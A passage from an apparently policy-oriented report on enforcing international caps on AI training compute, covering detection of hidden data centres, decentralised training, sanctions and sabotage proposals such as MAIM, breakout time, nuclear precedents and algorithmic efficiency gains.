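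Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data on chip ownership to estimate how many chips could be missing. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

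Most of those million chips are probably in the server rooms of firms too small to attract attention. But 120 H100s are enough to break the MIRI draft's training ban in 100 days, and a million is more than 8,000 times as many, so even a tiny hidden fraction matters. Inspectors cannot ignore the chips with known owners either, because they can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large sites. Ownership records can also be false, as they allegedly were in the Supermicro case.

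### Three tasks and their breaking points

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Governments then have three tasks: to stop anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, to find existing hidden capacity, and to prevent misuse at the sites they monitor. For the measures that serve each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for the "enforcement breaking point", the threshold, in FLOP or a similar metric, at which a measure stops working as violations need less and less compute.

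They find no such point for monitored sites. Inspectors watch each chip there individually, so it matters little how few chips a violation takes, although costs rise as more owners come under the rules. If inspectors can't work out what a site is doing, they can have its power cut. Tracking new chips also still works at low thresholds, because inspectors who have followed a chip from the factory can keep following it into a cluster of any size. Secret chip factories would become a concern at a very low threshold, but such a factory would be larger and easier to notice than the cluster its chips would fill, so governments would lose track of hidden clusters first.

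Enforcement fails when computing capacity is hidden. As the compute needed for a violation falls, it can fit in smaller, more ordinary buildings, of which there are far more. Drafters of international agreements have paid less attention to finding hidden data centres than to controlling known ones. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre list no measures for finding them.

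Even if governments could stop every leak of new chips, they would probably have to keep searching for old ones after the agreement began, because an unsuccessful search does not prove that there is nothing to find. Koopmanschap and Barten also compare only technical feasibility. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

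### What satellites can see

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. When it can't find a site in published images, it searches for documents, such as building permits, that give a precise address. Its public directory, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in August 2026. One entry, *Google Omaha*, combines images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts (MW) of power for computing and about 199,000 H100-equivalents.

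Large commercial sites like these are the easiest to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI warning that some data centres will be so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. Many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

Satellite images can reveal smaller sites to someone who knows what to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

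A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The table shows how long sites of each size would take, at half utilisation, to reach the compute thresholds of the lowest and highest proposed bans.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
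|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 317 years |

The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four sites are also weak evidence about small data centres in general, because a program that normally recognised half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

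Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the 10 MW figure assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. If the owner has tried, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

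Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising data centres whose locations are already known. If a program checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand false alarms to investigate. They would need other evidence to decide which flagged buildings to visit first.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year at half utilisation. It could break the MIRI draft's ban in little more than a day. To catch a violator who needs 100 days to break the ban, inspectors would have to find a site with about 120 H100s, which is more than 80 times smaller than satellites can reliably detect. Satellites are much more useful for enforcing a ban at 10^27 FLOP, because an undisguised site small enough to escape reliable detection would need more than three years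 to break it.

Better chips will make even the higher ban harder to enforce from space, because the cooling equipment a site needs depends on its power use, and each watt will deliver more computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents after three years and reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over nine months. Epoch AI's projection for the Omaha site implies even faster improvement, with 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or 2.7 times as much computing power per megawatt as the site has now.

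### Electricity, vibrations and network traffic

Electricity records can reveal data centres that look like ordinary buildings. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, whereas a data centre draws nearly the same amount all day. But so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with capacities of up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An inspector looking for a 100-chip cluster would have to pick it out from millions of American businesses with similar electricity demand.

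Records are therefore most useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 MW day and night deserves a visit, though neither fact alone would justify one. But the power company has to hand over the records, and a cheating government can forbid it to. A site with its own generators won't appear in the records. Scher and Thiergart point out that the American navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more, so a major power could run a secret site without using the public grid.

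Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures also show only the outside of a building, and they need permission to fly over it. Sensors near a suspected site can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, including those in underground facilities hidden from cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten regard such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since somebody has to know where to place them. Intercepting network traffic is unlikely to help much, because the distinctive exchanges of a training run take place between chips inside the building and very little of this data has to leave it.

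### Watching construction

A data centre is often easier to spot during construction than once it is running. An underwater site is the extreme case. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians usually have to fix faulty connections by hand.

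Once an underwater data centre was running, the sea would usually disperse its heat too well for satellites to detect. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km, which generally means inside the suspect's territorial waters. Even then, the hum of the electrical equipment would resemble that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations. But builders would need large pressure vessels from a small number of shipyards, and ships that can lay heavy power cables. Teague and colleagues estimate that there are about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, perhaps 20 to 30 of which can lay such cables. Analysts can track these ships by their radio transponders, and a ship that switches its transponder off attracts suspicion.

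Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary industrial building, because both are easier to build discreetly and to maintain. Construction on land also leaves traces, though fewer. Satellite archives show when land was cleared and when a roof went on, so governments could begin recording suspicious building work before any agreement existed. Starting early would help because inspectors could not watch the construction of a site finished before the agreement began.

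The need for repairs offers far less protection against small violations. At the rate Meta reported, a cluster of 120 H100s would have only about six interruptions in 100 days. It would also fit in an existing building, so there might be no construction to see.

### Staff, suppliers and spies

People can reveal sites that no sensor would find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself if governments implement it fully, and together the layers should make up for one another's failures.

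The equipment is much better at showing what known chips are doing than at finding unknown ones. To prevent undeclared clusters, the equipment-based layers rely on tracking chips from the factory or locking them so they work only when their owner complies. Baker and colleagues admit existing chips would be a challenge, though they think inspectors could verify the location and ownership of many of them later. That leaves mainly informants, interviews and spies for finding chips that have already disappeared.

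Large AI projects involve many potential informants. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94 per cent. With ten people, it would be less than 10 per cent. The chances would be lower still in a secret state project, since its leaders would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over some engineering work, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

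Rewards for informants, such as those in the pending American bill, could make each person more likely to report a violation. Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that an employer cannot easily silence them. Interviews could expose a violation even if nobody meant to report it, because several people might have to tell the same lie convincingly without contradicting each other. The host government must allow these meetings and interviews, but foreign intelligence agencies can work without its permission. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

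Suppliers' records can also help reveal hidden data centres, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips. The records might show large deliveries of cooling or electrical equipment to an address with no declared data centre. Auditors could also look for spending that a company cannot explain. A violator can forge documents, but this is riskier when the staff who handle them might talk to inspectors.

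Baker and colleagues treat supplier records, audits, satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters as only supplementary. Koopmanschap and Barten give satellites a larger role, but mostly discuss sites that nobody has disguised. Baker and colleagues want checks that would work against a state determined to hide its violation, and satellites do poorly by that standard. Still, disguising a site from satellites takes extra work and usually extra people, which gives informants more opportunities to report it.

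The six layers give little assurance that a strict cap is being followed. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A violator with 120 chips might need only a few people and one room.

### Tracking chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should focus more on chips than on buildings. They doubt anyone could reliably find every site that matters. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a cluster that size if it had the chips.

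A search for data centres would also take inspectors to many irrelevant sites, since more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. Some of these sites run classified government networks, so governments would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Inspectors who did get in would still have to check whether the building contained AI chips. Another reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to monitor chip production is that there are few chip factories. They would also monitor data-centre construction, but they trust that method less.

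The argument is convincing for new chips but only partly convincing for old ones, which investigators can track only by reconstructing years of sales from the records of manufacturers, distributors and customers.

Sales records can at least show how much remains to be found. If manufacturers had delivered a million chips to a country and owners there declared 980,000, inspectors would have to account for the other 20,000. Part of the gap would come from chips that had broken down or left the country, and part from clerical errors. Inspectors could ask the last recorded owners for proof of what happened to the missing chips, and concentrate their search for hidden data centres on the places where the records stop. The comparison would miss chips smuggled into the country, because those appear in another country's sales.

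### Training spread over several sites

Any limit based on the size of a site depends on large training runs needing large sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains why this has usually been true. Several times a second during training, the chips process some data, make a small improvement to the model and share it with one another. Chips that are far apart would spend much of their time waiting for these exchanges unless they had very fast connections.

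Low-communication training reduces the number and size of the exchanges between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine what the copies have learned. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some computation, but the method can work over much slower connections. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its latest system trained a model more than 20 times faster than conventional methods of synchronising distant sites. The system can also combine different generations of chips in one training run.

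*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models together over the internet. The companies train on a far larger scale. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that it used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips in total. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* found that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre, would be technically feasible. Companies have a lawful reason to train this way, since it is hard to get that much electricity in one place. Each of the 23 sites would also be far too large to escape notice.

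Smaller sites are harder for inspectors to find. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s and each below the 10 MW limit. Together they would have as many chips as one site with 100,000 H100s. Even if splitting the training run between sites made it 30 per cent slower, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in about five months. Satellites could help to enforce a ban against the single large site, but enforcing it against the smaller ones would depend on other evidence.

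A ban at 10^24 FLOP is much easier to break in this way. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates runs in which no site exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and the sites have only consumer-grade internet connections. He estimates that a violator could exceed 10^24 FLOP within two years with about $1.6 million of hardware, and 10^25 with about $31 million. Rahman works at MIRI, as do the drafters of the treaty.

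His simulation also suggests that the method becomes impractical by about 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size under the same restrictions would need about $3.8 billion of hardware, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Small sites have too little memory for the best size of model, and averaging the work of thousands of them wastes much of the computation. These figures extrapolate from smaller experiments, so they could be wrong in either direction. Rahman generally assumed that performance would worsen beyond tested scales, but newer results are already better than one of his assumptions. In a 2026 run called Covenant-72B, the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, and the developers compressed the exchanged data by a factor of about 146 with almost no loss of quality.

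Spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and usually raises it because some computation is wasted, so chip tracking remains useful. More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and neighbours who might notice something. If each of 20 sites independently had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. But Rahman warns that they might be unable to prove that a single small site belonged to a larger run. They would need records or a witness to find the rest.

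Besides chip tracking and informants, Rahman recommends forensic accounting, which could connect apparently unrelated sites through the money that pays for them. He would also require owners to register clusters based on memory as well as speed. Under the MIRI draft, registration depends only on speed, so a buyer can choose chips that are slow for their memory and fit a larger model into an unregistered site. With a memory limit, owners who obey the rules would have to register such sites, and inspectors who found an unregistered site over the limit would have a clear violation to charge.

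## Persuading and compelling states that refuse limits

If inspectors find an undeclared data centre belonging to a government that never joined an agreement, or has left one, the members must either persuade that government to close it or stop the work against its will. Advocates of limits propose starting with benefits for states that join. Members would refuse to sell chips to the rest, impose sanctions if that failed, and use sabotage or military force as a last resort.

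### Benefits for members

The main benefit that Scher and colleagues offer members in the MIRI draft is permission to use AI hardware. Under Article I, only members could own chips and chip factories that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task). Members could keep using their chips for approved work under monitoring, and Article VI presumes approval for AI chip sales between members. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, rests on a similar bargain, in which states that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections kept access to peaceful nuclear technology.

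This offer should appeal most to states that want many new chips. It should appeal less to a government that already owns some and is content with today's AI, because it can download openly released models and run them without joining. The draft would also let non-party states rent monitored chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end these rentals or bar non-parties from using members' AI models over the internet. Either step would make membership more valuable, but would also give the excluded state another reason to build its own data centres, which inspectors could not enter.

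Scher and colleagues would follow a nuclear precedent to cover Taiwan's chip factories without admitting Taiwan as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It accepts inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Refusing chips, machines and money

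The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Even a sale of machines between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, the two initial members of the Executive Council. A country could join, build a chip industry with imported machines and then leave, whereas imported chips would usually last it only a few years. The Council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to stop members from stockpiling them before leaving.

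Non-party states would also need the coalition's permission to buy advanced chips that are not used for AI. The draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. Members could therefore put pressure on a country's whole economy, though ordinary people would suffer much of the harm.

Article XII lists further steps short of force: trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and many of them would presumably dislike being confined to one country, so visa bans could be surprisingly effective. All these measures would work best against states that depend on imports, and China could hold out longer than most.

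### Sabotage and force in the MIRI draft

When one member suspects another of cheating, Article XI requires the accused to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Article XII would let any member act against another member or an outsider if there is credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence or is about to start. The permitted actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or try to change the target's regime. Other members promise not to retaliate.

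The attacker doesn't need the Council's approval before attacking. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Article II also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a run on 120 H100s could be grounds for using force. A missile strike on a room of servers would hardly be proportionate, but the state that wants to attack would decide whether it was.

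### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might resort to sabotage even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They reason that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. Rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

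The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the paper leaves unclear whether the three are predicting this behaviour or recommending it. Delaney treats it as a forecast in a later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Either way, it depends on three premises: rivals can see a dangerous project, they can disable it, and the prospect of this will deter anyone from starting one.

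#### Can rivals see a dangerous project?

States that want to enforce limits can probably detect the largest data centres in states that refuse them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, and that most AI companies protect their information so poorly that a capable state can steal it.

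However, Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a view of the building does not reveal what the AI inside can do. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, or might miss a real breakthrough because it involved no new buildings. The fear of missing a breakthrough makes an attack on a harmless project more likely, and a government that expects to be attacked has a reason to strike first.

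Hendrycks and his colleagues propose a red line they call an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human help. Hendrycks expects this to take months and to be noticeable from outside. David Abecassis, who also helped draft the MIRI treaty, doubts this in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argues that the process might be too fast for a rival to identify and stop, or might begin so gradually, as AI systems take over one research task after another, that no single step would justify an attack.

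Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that a vague red line can still deter. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. This comparison is not very reassuring, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, while a company could hand its research over to AI systems without outsiders knowing.

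Hendrycks and his colleagues would also use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government needs some means of detecting violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Inspectors could then look for physical objects, on site or with satellites, instead of guessing at a model's abilities, though this works much better for a site with 100,000 chips than for one with 100.

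#### Can they disable it?

A state could do a lot of damage to a frontier AI project. Such a project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all such attacks would take time and money away from research.

Most of this damage would delay a project without ending it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the model. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the malware reportedly used by the United States and Israel against Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips of different designs, spread across several places and operators, could be harder to destroy in one attack. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the American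 and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed both sides but never stopped either, although he says his sample is limited.

If an air strike destroyed 90 per cent of a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 10,000 chips, at half utilisation, would need about three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, compared with four months for the full site. The delay would be valuable, especially if diplomats could use it. But the remaining chips could still do enough training to break the MIRI draft's ban in little more than a day.

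Owners of AI projects can also prepare for an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if they made their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals would have only missiles to threaten them with, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore want states to leave their projects vulnerable on purpose, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Most governments would find this policy hard to justify to their voters and generals.

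#### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. If a government values success at twenty times the cost of the project, going ahead makes sense even if it expects sabotage to succeed nine times out of ten, because a one-in-ten chance of success is worth twice the cost. To deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten something besides the project, which makes war more likely.

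Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if the project continues. The developer must spend money on protection, and may choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignores repeated warnings, its rivals learn that its intentions are hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would continue regardless once it expected such a response.

A rival may also be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that under America's 2018 nuclear policy, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any sabotage and harden its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

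Hendrycks and Khoja reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. This answers some objections, but the victim of an air strike will usually know who launched it and may strike back. MAIM also works only if governments would risk war to stop a rival from dominating them, but not to dominate the rival. This could be true if they fear domination more than they want to dominate, but nobody knows whether they do.

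### Breakout time

When a state openly abandons an agreement, the other members have a limited time to respond, which arms-control experts call the breakout time. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, negotiators aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a state would need to build a dangerous system after deciding to ignore the limits.

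The more chips a state has installed, the shorter that time is. The level of the cap matters too, because a developer can legally train a model almost to the cap without causing alarm and then continue past it. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration. The table shows how long members would have between a run becoming illegal and reaching that level, at half utilisation.

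| H100-equivalents in the run | Time to react if the cap is 10^27 FLOP | Time to react if the cap is 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 months | 3.5 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 13 days |

With a million chips and the higher cap, the developers would finish before the MIRI draft's five-day deadline for answering a complaint. The real danger level could be far above both caps, which would make the choice between them matter less, or below the higher one, which would leave no time to react. A higher cap may also shorten the breakout time by permitting models good enough to help researchers build the next ones.

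Members could gain much more time by destroying chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. But everyone would lose the lawful uses of those chips, such as medical research and chatbots, and governments would be even less likely to sign, so Scher and colleagues' proposal keeps the chips. They are optimistic that inspections, combined with a real willingness to enforce the rules, would be enough, but they accept that breakout time may be too short.

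Some measures fall between keeping chips and destroying them. Inspectors could require slow connections between chips, so that the chips could still run finished models but large training runs would be impractical. This would give less protection as developers learn to train with less communication between chips. Scher and colleagues also mention installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and moving important hardware to third countries that could confiscate it. Both would make leaving an agreement much less attractive, but a government would have to let a rival or a host country cut off its computing power.

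Article XV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a state to announce its withdrawal 12 months in advance and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. They say that a state that leaves gives up its right to AI infrastructure and could still face Protective Actions. But a government that leaves to train a forbidden model has a strong reason to keep its chips.

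### What nuclear history shows

North Korea shows how little a notice period can achieve. It joined the NPT in 1985, expelled inspectors in late 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day when it first tried to withdraw in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but these have not made North Korea give up its weapons.

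Smugglers can also supply several governments at once. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network that had parts made in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai. The network operated for more than a decade before Western intelligence agencies had a shipment to Libya intercepted in 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, after months of talks in which it sought an end to its isolation. Intelligence and inducements helped persuade Libya, but only after Khan had supplied Iran and North Korea.

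Iran has faced nearly every measure on the ladder. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal, under which Iran reduced its uranium stock and admitted inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits. Israel and the United States bombed and damaged its nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, so inspectors knew less about what remained. An AI agreement could collapse as the 2015 deal did if one of its leading members changed its policy.

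The comparison with nuclear controls holds best for supply and inspection. A few companies control the hardest steps in making advanced chips, just as few suppliers make good centrifuge parts. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so large-scale continuous monitoring is possible.

The nuclear analogy is much weaker for the goods themselves. Hardly anyone outside a government needs highly enriched uranium, but thousands of companies have lawful uses for AI chips, and millions of those chips are already in circulation. Software is harder still to control, because a finished model can be copied to another country before a missile strike, while uranium has to be physically moved.

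The NPT has also succeeded, but by a standard that may be too low for AI. Its 191 parties include nearly every country, and analysts generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Still, India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues regard one superintelligence built outside the rules as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange. If they are right, an AI agreement would have to prevent even one such failure, whereas the NPT has had four in half a century.

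### Would force be legal?

The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, or a state may defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft invokes Article 51 and claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence could develop quickly.

Many lawyers accept that a state may use force just before an attack that is clearly imminent. A strike to stop a training run is much harder to justify this way, because the developer may not intend to attack anyone and the model may turn out to be harmless. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war and that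 norms will change once governments understand the danger, but a future change in norms would not make a strike legal now.

A treaty would do only a little to make strikes legal. Its members could agree not to object to strikes on one another, but they cannot sign away the rights of a state that never joined, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. Approval from the Security Council would make strikes legal. The United States and China could obtain it if they agreed and persuaded Britain, France and Russia not to use their vetoes, but any of these five countries could veto strikes on itself.

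### Escalation and false alarms

An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could lead to a nuclear war, which might be as bad as the outcome the attack was meant to prevent. In a commentary on AI and nuclear weapons, the Institute for Law & AI argues that countries would take great risks to preserve their ability to launch a nuclear strike if AI threatened it. Leaders might then put their forces on higher alert, or attack while they still could.

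Hendrycks and Khoja attribute such dangers to the race for superintelligence, not to their proposal. They believe agreed warnings and gradual steps would make uncontrolled conflict less likely. They have a point, because governments could sabotage one another's projects even if no one had written a theory of it. But a theory that presents sabotage as normal could make it easier for governments to order.

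False alarms would be dangerous even if the states acting on them meant well. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, although UN inspectors were in the country and had asked for more time. Evidence about an AI project would often be harder to judge than evidence about a weapons factory, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a lawful service. The MIRI draft's complaint procedure gives an accused member a chance to explain itself, and the Council may also ask a non-member for information. But Article XII lets a member skip the earlier steps in an emergency, when mistakes are most likely.

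### Two powers policing the rest

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China far more authority than any other member. Besides their vetoes over inspections and large training runs, they could amend the agreement by themselves. Other members could suggest changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. A member that disliked an amendment could leave only by giving up its large clusters.

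Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of who leads in AI, and they expect a small Council to act faster. They would also let it admit other powerful states. Their draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its training bans would also apply to the United States and China, whereas the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that it forbids to everyone else. But smaller countries would have to trust two rivals not to excuse each other's violations or use inspections and the threat of force for other purposes. A government that sees the system as a cartel might reasonably stay out, so a larger Council could bring more countries into the system even if it decided more slowly.

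### What governments said in 2026

Washington and Beijing did not propose anything like this ladder in the talks they announced in September 2026. Their channel for AI incidents could still reduce the risk of false alarms, because a government that saw something suspicious could ask the other about it before acting.

American threats have concerned trade. In November, the Commerce Department threatened import restrictions and blacklisting. A coalition could use these measures against a state that refused a cap, but Washington is using them to preserve its lead over China. Xi Jinping's offer of an open-source AI network could make a coalition less attractive to developing countries, which would have less to gain from joining if they could get useful AI from China without accepting a cap.

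## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability needs

A cap on AI compute could fail even if every state joined the coalition and it found every hidden chip, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. They publish many of these methods, and inspectors can't confiscate a method as they can a chip. How soon the cap would fail depends on how fast the methods improve, and estimates range from about 1.6-fold to sixtyfold a year.

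### Where the gains come from

When a new method matches an old one's performance with 1/f of the compute, researchers call f the compute-equivalent gain. They usually call growth in this gain "algorithmic progress", although some of it comes from better training text rather than better algorithms.

Some gains come from a network's architecture, the way it arranges its calculations. Before 2017, many of the best language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Then researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models of both kinds for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach modest accuracy and 29 times as much to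 reach higher accuracy.

Developers have also improved how they divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. A 2020 OpenAI study led many of them to spend most of any increase in compute on bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 compute budgets.

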